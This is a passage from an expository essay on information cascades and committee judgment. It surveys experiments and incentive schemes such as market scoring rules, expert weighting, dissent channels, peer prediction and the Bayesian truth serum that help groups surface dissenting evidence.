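In practice, people also have to use what others tell them. *An Experimental Test of Advice and Social Learning* (Çelen, Kariv and Schotter, 2010) compared people who saw the previous person's decision with people who received that person's advice. A computer drew a random number between −10 and 10 for each of eight people, who took turns betting on whether the sum of all eight numbers was positive or negative. A correct bet earned $2. Before seeing their own number, each person chose a cutoff, and the computer bet on "positive" for them if their number was above it.

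In one version, each person saw only the previous person's bet. In another, they saw only the previous person's advice, which was also either "positive" or "negative". Advisers earned an extra $1 if the next person bet correctly. The best advice is to repeat one's own bet, so in theory advice and bets carry the same information.

The subjects treated them very differently:

| Choice of cutoff | After seeing a bet | After receiving advice |
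|---|---|---|
| Leaned the same way as the predecessor | 44.2% | 74.1% |
| Neutral | 16.6% | 9.1% |
| Leaned the other way | 39.2% | 16.8% |

The two versions differed in how often subjects were willing to lean the same way, but those who did leaned about equally far in both. Advice brought subjects closer to the best strategy, and they earned more. To check that the cutoffs hadn't produced this result, Çelen and colleagues also ran a version in which people saw their own number and the previous bet before betting directly, and subjects still did better with advice.

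The experiment shows that people can neglect information in others' actions that they would use if someone stated it as a recommendation. It doesn't show that reasons help, because the advice contained none. The bonus may have made people more willing to follow the advice, since it gave them grounds to trust their adviser. Following more readily also helped here because the subjects had been following too little. In theory, the second person should go against a predecessor only when their own number is more than 5 in the opposite direction, and the eighth only when it is more than about 8.2. On a committee whose members already copy one another too much, recommendations without reasons could make the copying worse.

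### Kidneys that patients refused without saying why

*The Sound of Silence* (Zhang, 2010) studies the queue for kidneys from deceased donors in the United States, where patients see earlier refusals but not the reasons for them. The organ network offers each kidney to one compatible patient after another until somebody accepts, so a patient who receives an offer knows that everyone ahead in the queue has turned it down. Those refusals are bad news for the next patient only if a doctor doubted the kidney's quality. Earlier patients may instead have refused because their tissue matched it poorly, because they were too ill for surgery that day, or because they could wait for a better one.

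Zhang analysed 9,384 decisions by 338 patients about 275 kidneys at a large organ procurement organisation in Texas. Patients accepted only 2.9% of offers. After adjusting for the characteristics of patients and kidneys, including how long a kidney had been on ice, each earlier refusal lowered the odds that the next patient would accept by about 1.4%, which compounds to about a third after thirty refusals.

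The study also compared 58 pairs of kidneys in which both came from the same donor and had identical clinical measurements. On average, the 30th patient in the queue accepted one kidney of the pair and the 45th accepted the other. Zhang calls this a first sign that refusals feed on themselves, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The comparison puts whichever kidney found a taker sooner in the first group, so there would be a gap even if patients ignored one another completely. If every offer had the same independent 2.9% chance of acceptance, luck alone would separate the two kidneys by about 34 places on average. (Real queues are finite and acceptance rates vary along them, so the true figure would be smaller.)

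The stronger evidence comes from a model of how patients weigh a kidney offer against the prospect of a better one later. A version in which patients learn from earlier refusals fitted the data better than either one in which they learned nothing from each other or one in which they all knew something bad about the kidney that the researcher couldn't see.

Knowing why earlier patients refused a kidney can change whether the next patient judges it better or worse than average. Suppose the average quality of kidneys is 0, and both quality and the error in a doctor's assessment have a variance of 1. The first two patients' doctors rate a kidney +1 and +0.5, but both patients refuse it because of poor tissue match. The third patient's doctor rates it 0. If the third patient knows all three ratings, the average quality of 0 counts as a fourth rating, so the best estimate of the kidney's quality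 is the sum of the ratings divided by four, or about +0.4. If the third patient knows only their own doctor's rating and that the first two patients refused, the best estimate is below average.

Zhang simulated what would have happened if patients had learned the concerns behind earlier refusals, and concluded that they would have made much better use of the kidneys. Zhang assumed that patients would report their reasons truthfully and that doctors' assessments are right on average. Even so, the potential gain is considerable, because more than 10% of kidneys from dead donors went to waste after repeated refusals. The network said in 2002 that most refused kidneys were of acceptable quality.

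### Keeping one's own impression separate

A person who hears a colleague's opinion and finds it persuasive ought to change her mind. If she then reports only her new opinion, she passes on some of her colleague's evidence as though it were her own. To avoid this, some people report both their independent impression, which is what they would think if they gave no weight to others' disagreement, and their all-things-considered view, which takes others' opinions into account.

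Suppose a toxicologist, a statistician and a doctor start from even odds that a drug is safe. The toxicologist has studied an animal trial and reports 80%. The statistician has found nothing either way but respects the toxicologist, so he also reports 80%. The doctor, who has no evidence of her own, combines these as two separate findings and arrives at 94%. If the toxicologist takes that figure as support, she will become more confident too, although all three opinions rest on one animal trial. Had the statistician said "50% on my own evidence, 80% because of the toxicologist's report", the doctor would have counted the trial once and stopped at 80%.

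In a cascade, each member votes on an all-things-considered view without sharing the evidence behind it. The third panel member's signal favours rejection, so her independent impression is that approval is only 30% likely to be right, but her all-things-considered view is that it is 70% likely. Her vote reflects only the second number. If she reported both, her colleagues would get the same information as from the note that ended the cascade.

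Someone combining several people's opinions needs their independent impressions, while someone who has to act alone should act on the all-things-considered view. The third patient in a kidney queue would be foolish to ignore what two good doctors had found just to stay independent.

Once people know what a respected colleague thinks, they can't easily say what they would have thought otherwise, so it is safer for them to write down their own impression first. Even impressions formed independently can rest on the same evidence, such as a trial that two people have both read, so each person still needs to say what they relied on.

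### What watching does to a committee

So far, people have shared their evidence with colleagues who want to use it. When outsiders can also see it, they may use it to judge the people who provided it. Committee members who expect this may start saying whatever makes them look competent.

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested this with 132 students in Zurich. Committees of two guessed whether a jar was blue or red. Blue was the status quo, so the committee chose red only if both members voted for it. On average, a quarter of members were well informed, meaning they knew the right colour. The others had a signal that was right 55% of the time. Members took a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. A third student then estimated how likely it was that each member was well informed, and this estimate alone determined the members' pay.

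In some sessions the observer saw only the committee's decision. In others the observer also saw each member's vote, and in a third set could follow the straw poll and chat as well.

| Share of wrong decisions | Only the decision visible | Votes visible | Votes and discussion visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| When blue was right | 28% | 16% | 16% |
| When red was right | 26% | 46% | 51% |
| Overall | 27% | 31% | 33% |
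| When red was right, one member knew it and the other's signal said blue | 0% | 23% | 45% |

The damage is clearest in the last row, where only one member of the pair knew the answer. When the observer could see only the decision, the other member always believed her and the committee always got it right. When the observer could follow the discussion, almost half of these committees got it wrong. Many uninformed members stuck to their first position because switching from blue to red would have shown the observer that they hadn't known the answer.

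Being watched also made members less truthful. When the observer could see only the decision, more than 90% of members said whether they were well informed, and almost none lied. When the observer could also see the chat, only half said whether they were well informed. Four in five of those claimed to be, and about half of these claims were false.

According to the theory, making votes visible but keeping the discussion private should have done no harm, because members could still be frank with each other before voting. In the experiment, it led to nearly as many errors as making both visible, partly because 19% of well-informed members misled their colleague in the straw poll. The observer judged each member mainly on their own vote, so these members lost nothing if the committee went wrong, and they may have hoped to stand out. Alan Greenspan, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, worried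 that forced openness would drive honest discussion into private meetings beforehand. In the experiment, 89% of members said in the private chat whether they were well informed, and few of them lied. On this evidence, such meetings would restore most of the honesty but do little to improve the decisions.

Visible votes made committees less accurate and more cautious. Members who stick to their first position seldom reach the unanimity needed for a change, so they make fewer wrong changes but miss more right ones. Someone who fears a wrong change much more than a missed one might therefore prefer visible votes. The overall differences in accuracy are small for an experiment of this size, and the contrast between the two colours is much better established. The students earned nothing for a correct decision, so the experiment exaggerates a motive that most real experts share only in part.

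In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) ran an experiment in which the decision did matter to the members. Committees of two decided whether to go ahead with a risky project. Going ahead made both members look competent, because it suggested that their signals had agreed, so in theory members who cared about their reputation should have approved some bad projects. Members whose pay depended partly on outsiders' opinion of them approved bad projects no more often than members whose pay didn't.

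In some sessions, members could also tell the outsiders how confident they were in the decision. Outsiders learned considerably more about members' ability from decisions and statements together than from decisions alone, although in theory the statements should have been uninformative because anyone can claim to be confident. Members in this experiment discussed the project in private, spoke publicly only afterwards, and didn't know their own ability. These conditions may explain why watching did less harm than in Zurich. Renes and Visser also cite Mattozzi and Nakaguma (2023), who found that secrecy may help or hurt depending on how members' ability and biases combine.

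### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best-known evidence from a real committee concerns the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates in the United States. Before 1993, it published its members' votes but not transcripts of what they said. It then began to release transcripts, with a delay of several years. In 2008, Ellen Meade and David Stasavage reported that members had become less willing to voice disagreement after the decision to publish. Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat later analysed the transcripts by computer. According to Fehrler and Hughes's summary of an early version of that work, the discussions became more scripted, and younger members, who had more of their careers ahead of them, began to talk more like the chairman.

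This fits the idea that watched experts conform, but it doesn't establish why they do. Fehrler and Hughes point out that other researchers used the same data as Meade and Stasavage to support a different theory of members' motives. The Federal Reserve may also have its own culture. Evidence of conformity also doesn't establish whether the committee made worse decisions. People who know that others will read their remarks have a reason to prepare, and in the final version of their study, Hansen, McMahon and Prat concluded that this benefit probably outweighed the harm from conformity.

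### Publishing evidence, votes or names

A committee can decide separately whether to publish its evidence, its votes and its members' names. Publishing the evidence gives later decision-makers the information that a cascade would lose, and they can use it without knowing who supplied it. For example, the next patient in the kidney queue needs to know that an earlier refusal was due to a poor tissue match, but not which patient it involved.

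A vote count without names adds less, though it shows whether the committee was divided. It also gives members less anonymity than it seems to, because outsiders may be able to guess who dissented on a small committee, and a unanimous count shows how everyone voted.

Outsiders need names to reward or punish individual members, so names create most of the pressure to posture. In the Zurich experiment, all visible votes and discussion had names attached, so the experiment can't show whether an anonymous vote count or an anonymous summary of the arguments would have done the same harm. In theory, either should do less, since a member can't lose her reputation over a change of mind that nobody can trace to her.

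To get the benefit of disclosure with the fewest drawbacks, a committee could discuss in private and then publish its data, reasons and vote count without saying who argued what. It would publish after members had recorded their own judgments, so that the published material didn't replace those judgments. Members would be less accountable, since outsiders couldn't tell a careful member from a careless one. The organiser could still keep a confidential record of who said what, which is needed to find out later whose judgment was good.

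## Rewarding dissent that proves right

An organiser who records each person's judgment can later reward those who proved right. The simplest scheme, paying each member for her own accuracy, doesn't stop a cascade, because copying others is often more likely to be right. Suppose the third panel member earns $100 for a correct vote. She has heard two approvals, but her own signal favours rejection. If she thinks approval is 70% likely to be right, she expects to earn $70 by approving and $30 by rejecting. Raising the prize to $1,000 raises the expected cost of dissent from $40 to $400.

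Higher pay may even make wrong cascades last longer. In Goeree and colleagues' model, people break with a cascade less often when mistakes cost them more, and a wrong cascade can end only if somebody breaks with it.

### Paying for the group's accuracy

In *Information Cascades* (2001), Hung and Plott repeated Anderson and Holt's urn experiment with three payment rules. Each private draw was right two times in three. The first rule, as in the original, paid people for their own accuracy, and cascades formed again. The second gave everyone $2 if the majority was right and took $2 from everyone if it was wrong, regardless of what each person had announced. The third paid mainly for conformity, because people gained or lost 75 cents depending on whether they matched the majority and only 25 cents depending on whether they were right.

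Sunstein (2018) reports in *Group Judgments* that when people's pay depended on the majority being right, 92% of announcements matched the speaker's own draw. When pay depended mainly on conformity, 65% did, and cascades formed in 97% of rounds. In theory, about 74% of announcements would match in a queue of ten people who cared only about their own accuracy. Among people whose draw contradicted the announcement just before theirs, only about 11% of second speakers copied it when they were paid for their own accuracy, compared with 72% of speakers under the conformity rule.

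In one conformity round, the first person drew a misleading ball and announced the wrong urn. The next nine people all agreed with her, although seven of the ten draws pointed to the right urn. If everyone in a queue of ten repeated the first announcement, on average 40% of announcements would contradict the speaker's own draw. The observed figure was 35%, so the group often did little better than letting one person decide.

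Paying people when the majority is right gives them the motive that Dekel and Piccione assumed when they found that voting in turn need not lose any information. Their argument requires each voter to imagine an evenly split vote, which few people probably do. Sunstein's explanation is simpler. He argues that a group is very likely to be right if everyone reports what they saw, so people who gain from the group's success have a reason to report it.

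The scheme gives people much less reason to gather evidence. On a panel of nine with signals as accurate as these draws, the other eight split evenly only 17% of the time. A member who tosses a coin instead of looking at her evidence therefore loses only about 11 cents on average under Hung and Plott's $2 rule. On a panel of 25, she loses less than 3 cents. Participants in the laboratory received their signals for free, so the experiment could not reveal this problem. A real panel member who has to read a thousand pages of trial data may leave the reading to her colleagues.

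### Paying people whom others follow

In a queue where people choose for themselves, an organiser can instead pay each person for the accuracy of those who come later. The Noisy Channel's *information cascades revisited* (2012) suggests an extreme version, which rewards everyone solely on whether the last person is right. Everyone before her then does best to reveal their own evidence, and she can follow the majority. This collects all the evidence, but everyone else chooses less accurately than they could, so hospitals that must each pick a treatment would not accept it.

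Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, worked out how to balance the two aims. They imagined a planner who can tell each person in an endless queue how to respond to their signal. The planner wants everyone to choose well but gives less weight to people further back. A person who acts on a contrary signal probably makes a worse choice but certainly gives later people better information, so the planner weighs that loss against the gain.

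The planner's discounting has the same effect as a constant chance that the queue will end after each person. For the basic model with signals that are right 70% of the time, this gives the following results:

| People expected to come after each person | Lead at which the planner allows a cascade | Chance that the cascade is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None (each person cares only about their own choice) | 2 | 15.5% |
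| 9 | 3 | 7.3% |
| 19 | 4 | 3.3% |
| 99 | 6 | 0.6% |

Some herding remains however much the planner cares about later people, as long as she gives them less than full weight and no single signal can be overwhelming. Well before certainty, the loss from following a contrary signal outweighs the value of the information it gives later people. At a lead of two, someone with a contrary signal still thinks the popular option is 70% likely to be right, so choosing the other one lowers her chance of being right by 40 percentage points. At a lead of six, she thinks it is 98.6% likely, so choosing the other one lowers her chance by 97 points, and several more people in a row would have to do the same before anybody changed their mind.

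The planner cannot see anyone's signal, so she can't order people to follow it. Smith and colleagues prove that payments can produce the same behaviour, and that with two options the right payments reward a person when the next one imitates them. They compare this to the way academics gain from citations.

A simplified version shows why it works. The first two panel members have approved. The third earns $1 for being right, and the organiser offers her a further $1.50 if she rejects and the fourth member then rejects too. Her rejection would cut the lead for approval to one, so the fourth member would follow his own signal. If her signal favours rejection, she thinks his has a 42% chance of favouring it too. She then expects to earn 93 cents by rejecting (30 cents for being right and 63 cents for being followed) and 70 cents by approving. If her signal favours approval, she thinks he is only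 33% likely to reject, so she expects to earn 57 cents by rejecting and 93 cents by approving. In both cases, she does best to follow her signal.

The fourth member's choice can be used in place of the truth because it reflects his own evidence. If he were in a cascade and copied her automatically, the same payment would reward her for joining the crowd, but the theorem excludes that case. This also separates the scheme from Hung and Plott's conformity rule, under which people earned more by matching the majority than by giving later people new information.

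The bonus must also be the right size. In this example, a bonus below about $0.95 leaves the third member silent, while one above about $2.60 makes her reject even when her evidence favours approval. To set the bonus, an organiser would need a fair idea of how accurate the members' signals are and how far opinion already leans, and would have to recalculate it for each person. The scheme is therefore more useful for showing what kind of incentive to offer than for setting actual payments.

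When signals vary in strength, the planner also wants people to lean toward the unpopular choice. Smith and colleagues illustrate this with a professor who must write either a "high-brow" or a "low-brow" paper, and a student who sees his choice before making her own. A professor who cares only about himself always writes the low-brow paper if high-brow work starts with less than a one-in-three chance of being in fashion. One who cares only about his student always writes it only if that chance starts below one in five. If the chance starts at 20%, this second professor writes the high-brow paper once his evidence raises it above 33%. If it starts at 50%, his threshold is 42%. The student learns more from the unpopular choice because it surprises her more, so the professor makes it on weaker evidence. This result holds for many smooth distributions of signals but not for the basic model, in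 which people have only two possible signals and the planner can only delay the cascade.

### Paying for an improvement on the group's forecast

An organiser who will learn the outcome can avoid much of this calculation by asking for probabilities. A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people maximise their expected payment by stating the probability they believe. The logarithmic rule, for example, pays the natural logarithm of the probability someone gave to the outcome that occurred.

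On its own, a proper scoring rule gives a member who copies a good forecast the same score as the person who worked it out. In 2003, Robin Hanson proposed market scoring rules, which pay people only for changing the group's forecast. Anyone may replace the current probability with a new one, and they later earn the new forecast's score minus the old one's. Someone who agrees with the group and leaves the forecast unchanged earns nothing.

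Suppose a group puts the chance that a product will cause serious harm at 10%, and a dissenter moves it to 30%. If harm occurs, she earns ln(0.30/0.10), or +1.10. If it doesn't, she earns ln(0.70/0.90), or −0.25. If she is right that the chance is 30%, her expected gain is

0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25 ≈ 0.15

If voters had simply been paid for a correct vote of "safe" or "harmful", she would have voted "safe" with everyone else, because she thinks there is a 70% chance that the product is safe.

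Her expected gain depends on what she believes and what she reports:

| What she believes | Leaves it at 10% | Moves it to 20% | Moves it to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| 20% | 0 | +0.04 | +0.02 |
| 30% | 0 | +0.13 | +0.15 |

In each row, she does best by reporting what she believes. Pretending to be alarmed loses money on average, and exaggerating a real concern earns her less on average than stating it accurately.

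The rule also encourages members to keep revealing their signals where votes would start a cascade. After two favourable signals, a third member with a contrary signal gains 0.07 on average by lowering the forecast for approval from 84.5% to 70%, and one with a favourable signal gains 0.03 by raising it to 93%. The reward shrinks as the group becomes surer. After five more favourable signals than unfavourable ones, a contrary signal is worth less than 0.01, so the organiser may need to multiply the payments to give members enough reason to speak.

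Hanson's rule limits how much the organiser can lose. If one person moves the forecast from 10% to 30% and another then moves it to 20%, the scores for the intermediate forecast cancel, and the organiser pays the same total as for a single move from 10% to 20%. If the forecast starts at 50%, she can lose at most ln 2 (about 0.69) times the sum she chose as the unit.

People who can trade more than once may still hold back. Yiling Chen, Hanson and several colleagues found in 2010 that traders do best to report honestly and at once if their signals are independent given the truth, as in the cascade model. If the signals are related in other ways, a trader can sometimes gain by waiting, or by bluffing first and correcting the price later. Letting each committee member move the forecast only once removes this opportunity.

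### Markets inside companies

The best study of these incentives inside organisations is Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz's 2015 analysis of prediction markets at Google, Ford and an anonymous materials company. Employees traded contracts whose value depended on later events, such as sales figures or whether a project would meet its deadline. The markets had few traders and small prizes, and some traders could influence the events they were betting on. Even so, the prices were more accurate than the companies' expert forecasts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. This means the typical error was up to about 13% smaller, a useful but not dramatic improvement.

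Google's market was consistently biased towards outcomes that were good for Google. Experienced traders and those with better records tended to bet against this bias, and the market's inefficiencies generally shrank over time. This bias is the worrying one for safety decisions, because employees would probably also be too optimistic about whether their own product was safe. The finding also gives some support to rewarding dissent, since the people who profited were often correcting their colleagues.

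Asking people to report probabilities directly can also provide this benefit. In a forecasting tournament with more than 2,400 participants, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues randomly assigned people to trade in markets or to report probabilities. They reported in 2017 that market prices beat a simple average of the reported probabilities. But team members' probabilities beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected the average for excessive caution. A 2024 follow-up found no statistically significant difference between markets and team forecasts. It also found that selecting a small group of forecasters with excellent records mattered more than which system they used.

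The follow-up also found that markets using Hanson's logarithmic rule were more accurate than markets in which traders had to find someone to take the other side of a bet, especially when few people were trading. This matters for a committee because a dissenter on a panel of twelve may find nobody willing to bet against her at a fair price, whereas under Hanson's rule the organiser always takes the other side of her bet.

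### Giving good judges more weight

A dissenter with a good record can gain influence instead of money. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed the best-known method for this and described it in a 1991 book. Experts answer the organiser's real questions and test questions from the same field, whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the truth 90% of the time.

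The method scores each expert on calibration and on how narrow their ranges are. Calibration measures how well the true answers fit the expert's ranges. Of twenty true answers, a well-calibrated expert should expect one below the range, nine between the bottom and the median, nine between the median and the top, and one above. Counts of one, ten, eight and one give a calibration score of about 0.97 out of 1. An overconfident expert with five answers in each of these four places gets about 0.0001. The score for narrowness keeps experts from doing well by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cutoff.

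Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 studies carried out since 2006. They calculated weights from some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. In 2021, Cooke and two colleagues extended the data to about 530 experts and 580 test questions, and rejected the idea that experts differed only by luck. The median of a performance-weighted combination of the experts' full ranges improved on a plain average of their medians by 65%. With equal weights, the improvement was 46%, so much of the gain came from using each expert's uncertainty and a smaller part from identifying the better experts.

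Cooke helped to produce most of this evidence, and the method depends on whether skill at the test questions carries over to the question that matters. An expert who predicts routine side effects well may have no special insight into a failure nobody has seen before. But unlike betting on the outcome, the method lets the organiser calculate the weights before anyone knows whether the dissenter was right. A committee could use it to notice that the only member worried about a product also has the best record.

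### Assigned and sincere dissenters

Many organisations appoint a devil's advocate instead of waiting for someone to disagree. She must argue against the favoured option whatever she thinks of it. In the cascade model, her objection adds nothing because it doesn't reveal her private signal. She helps only if she finds facts or arguments that others can check for themselves.

Experiments suggest that a devil's advocate sometimes improves decisions. In a 1990 meta-analysis, Charles Schwenk found that groups and individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better decisions than those who received only an expert's recommendation. He found no clear difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry, in which one side presents a complete alternative plan. In a 1986 experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan, groups that used either method produced better recommendations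 than groups that sought consensus. But the consensus groups were happier with the process and keener to keep working together, which may help explain why organisations abandon the other two methods.

Sincere dissent seems to work better than assigned dissent. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published two experiments on this in 2001. In one, groups with someone who really held a minority view came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one whose assigned argument matched what she was known to believe. In the other, hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. People may find it easier to dismiss an objection when they know the person raising it is playing a part.

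In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared real dissent with that of an appointed devil's advocate, using 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups, all members had privately chosen the same option, while in others somebody had chosen differently. Real disagreement made groups less inclined to look only for information that supported the majority, and it reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

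These studies mostly measured the range of ideas, the quality of written recommendations or the information people asked for, not whether a decision later proved right. They don't conflict with Schwenk's result, since he compared devil's advocacy with having no organised opposition, while Nemeth and colleagues compared it with sincere dissent. An organiser can't order someone to disagree sincerely, but she can choose members who already disagree. If she has collected written judgments first, she can find the most worried member and ask them to explain their concerns.

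She can also make disagreement less risky. Sunstein describes experiments in which groups first did a task that called for either critical thinking or getting along. The groups that had practised critical thinking later shared far more of the facts that only one member knew. He suggests redefining a "team player" as someone who makes the group more likely to be right, even by upsetting a consensus. This takes almost no effort, but the laboratory exercise only had to overcome shyness among strangers, while a junior employee who contradicts her manager may suffer for it for years.

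### Formal dissent channels

Some public bodies give staff a formal way to take a disagreement beyond their managers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, lets employees file a differing professional opinion when they think the agency is wrong on a technical matter. The employee normally raises the issue informally first. If that fails, a small panel of people not involved in the original decision reviews the case. The employee can propose names for one of the places on the panel. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal to a more senior official, and may ask the agency to publish the file.

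Employees file only a few of these a year, and the agency doesn't always accept their arguments. In 2013, Michael Peck, who had been the agency's senior on-site inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that new findings about nearby earthquake faults put the plant in breach of its licence. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014. No large earthquake has struck the plant since, but that hardly settles who was right, since both sides would have expected a decade without one. In 2016, seven of the agency's electrical engineers instead petitioned it under a procedure open to any member of the public, asking it to make plants fix a weakness in their power supplies or shut down.

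The US State Department set up its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send messages to senior officials, and the department's policy planning staff must reply. Diplomats sent only about 120 messages in the first forty years. In July 2021, 23 officials at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the city could fall soon after American troops left. Kabul fell the following month. The warning had reached Washington only weeks earlier, and it did not prevent the chaotic evacuation.

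Rules against retaliation provide limited protection. One of the channel's first users was Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, who protested in 1971 against his government's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. He lost his post, but the diplomats' professional association gave him an award for his dissent, as it has for others since 1968. Such awards recognise courage and good argument, so judges can give them before events show whether the dissenter was right.

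The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears employment disputes in the US government, surveyed federal employees in 2010. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed that others had identified them as the source, about a third said they had faced reprisals or threats of them. This is only a rough guide to the risk a reward would have to outweigh, because it relies on employees' perceptions and covers accusations of wrongdoing, which are more provocative than technical disagreements. If a dissenter sees a one-in-three chance of reprisals that would cost her $30,000, her expected loss is $10,000. Her expected gain in the forecasting example was 0.15 units, so each unit would have to be worth about $67,000 to cover the expected loss from speaking under her own name. Protecting her identity would be much cheaper than offering a reward that large.

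### Dissent for show

Rewards for dissent may attract people who disagree just to collect them. A bonus for correct dissent with no penalty for mistaken dissent does this. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of harm would object every time, because she might win the bonus and has nothing to lose. If people care about the payment, Hanson's rule prevents this by charging those who move the forecast the wrong way.

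Contests bring back the incentive to misreport, even when they use a proper scoring rule. Suppose twenty panel members all believe that the chance of harm is 10%, and the member with the best score wins a single prize, split equally in a tie. If everyone reports 10%, each can expect a twentieth of the prize. A member who reports 30% instead wins the whole prize if harm occurs, which doubles her expected share to a tenth. An organisation that promotes its single best forecaster creates the same incentive. Paying every member according to her own score removes this incentive.

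Reputational rewards are harder to control than financial ones. An analyst who becomes famous for predicting one disaster may do well even if she has predicted ten others that never happened. The remedy is to publish, or at least keep, her whole record, including the false alarms. Sunstein also points out that some silence is useful, because a member who defers to better-informed colleagues may keep a bad idea out of the discussion. A committee wants only dissent that has evidence behind it.

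### Harms that seldom happen

The more serious problem with waiting for dissent to prove right is that disasters are rare. If a dissenter correctly says that each decision carries a 3% risk of harm when her colleagues say 1%, there is still a 74% chance that ten decisions will pass without harm. She will then have lost a little money on each decision under the logarithmic rule, and her colleagues will look wiser than she does.

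Skill can take many decisions to show. In the example with 10% and 30%, the dissenter gains an average of 0.15 per decision, with a standard deviation of 0.62. It takes about 65 independent decisions before her expected total is two standard deviations above zero. With 1% and 3%, the average gain falls to 0.013 and the standard deviation to 0.19, so it takes about 840, and few committees make that many comparable decisions in their members' careers.

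An organiser can find out sooner who was right by asking about things that happen more often or sooner. Besides forecasting whether a drug will eventually leave the market, a drug panel might forecast how many serious side effects doctors will report in the first six months, or whether a planned follow-up trial will confirm the benefit. Cooke's test questions serve the same purpose. The drawback is that people become good at forecasting common problems and receive no reward for thinking about unprecedented ones.

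Bets also fail to reward a dissenter who persuades the committee to reject a product. Nobody ever finds out whether the product would have caused harm, so the organiser has to cancel the bet and she earns nothing. She may even do better by keeping quiet until the committee has approved the product and then betting on harm. Yiling Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that a decision-maker can restore the incentive to report honestly by giving every option some chance of being chosen at random and paying more when an unlikely option is chosen. A regulator could hardly approve a suspect drug by lottery, but it might allow a small trial. Where even a trial is too dangerous, payment has to depend on something other than the outcome, such as a comparison with other people's reports.

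## Scoring judgments when no outcome is observed

Paying members for accuracy does not work when a committee refuses a product, or when a harm may take years to appear. It can also fail when members influence the outcome themselves. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives the example of an admissions committee member with a veto, who can always make the outcome match her rating by turning the student down.

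When no outcome is observed, the organiser can compare members' reports with one another. Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum use this comparison to reward honest reports, while the surprisingly popular rule uses it to choose an answer.

### Peer prediction

Paying people for matching someone else's report encourages them to hide unusual evidence. In Miller and colleagues' example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is good, 85% of the people who try it have a good experience, and if it is bad, 45% do. Someone who has a bad experience still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next person will have a good one. If she earns a dollar for matching that person's report, she can expect to earn more by reporting "good".

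Peer prediction treats her report as a forecast instead. She privately tells the organiser "good" or "bad". The organiser picks another rater and works out how likely that person is to say "good", given the first report. The answer is 71% if she said "good" and 54% if she said "bad". A proper scoring rule then scores this forecast against what the other rater actually says. With the logarithmic rule, her expected scores are:

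| Her experience | If she reports "good" | If she reports "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.60 | −0.66 |
| Bad | −0.75 | −0.69 |

She does best by being honest in both cases, provided she expects the other rater to be honest. She doesn't have to calculate anything. The scores are all negative, but the organiser can add a fixed sum to every payment without changing anyone's incentives.

The method also works when people report in turn. The organiser updates the forecast after each report and scores each person against the next person's report, so people do best to report their evidence even when it contradicts a long run of earlier reports. The last person has no successor to be scored against and therefore no reason to be honest, which would undermine the incentives of everyone before her. Miller and colleagues suggest keeping the last three reports sealed until all three are in, and scoring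 each against another of the three.

The incentive is weak, however. Someone who says "good" without trying the product can expect a score of about −0.66, while someone who tries it and reports honestly can expect about −0.63, a difference of 0.024 before rounding. If trying the product takes $100 worth of someone's time, each unit of score must be worth more than about $4,100 to make it worthwhile. Her pay would then vary by about $3,700 depending on what one other person said. Scoring her against several people and averaging the results would reduce this variation.

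The organiser also needs to know the 85% and 45% figures. A website with thousands of past ratings can estimate them, but a committee judging a new kind of product has few past ratings to use.

### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004, Drazen Prelec published a method that works even if the organiser doesn't know these figures. In the Bayesian truth serum, each person answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. If person r gives answer k, her score is

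ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share, and yⱼ is her own prediction. The organiser chooses α, a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. The term before α raises her score if her answer is more common than people predicted. The sum after α is zero if her prediction is perfect and negative otherwise.

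An honest answer tends to score well on that term because people treat their own view as evidence about what others think. Someone who is worried about a product expects more people to be worried than her colleagues expect. She should therefore expect the group to underestimate how common her view is.

Suppose a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. If it is safe, 80% of reviewers see reassuring evidence, and if it is unsafe, 60% still do. A reviewer who sees reassuring evidence thinks the system is 57% likely to be safe and expects 71% of reviewers to say "safe". One who sees worrying evidence thinks it is only 33% likely to be safe, but still expects 67% to say so. In a large group of honest reviewers, the scores for each answer, leaving out the part for predictions, are:

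| Answer | If the system is safe | If the system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | +0.13 | −0.15 |
| "Unsafe" | −0.39 | +0.27 |

The worried reviewer expects to score 0.05 by saying "unsafe" and −0.06 by saying "safe". The reassured reviewer expects to score 0.01 by saying "safe" and −0.10 by saying "unsafe". The organiser can calculate every score from the reports, without learning whether the system was safe.

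The original formula needs a large group, because in a small one each person's answer noticeably changes the shares that determine her score. Later versions work with as few as three people.

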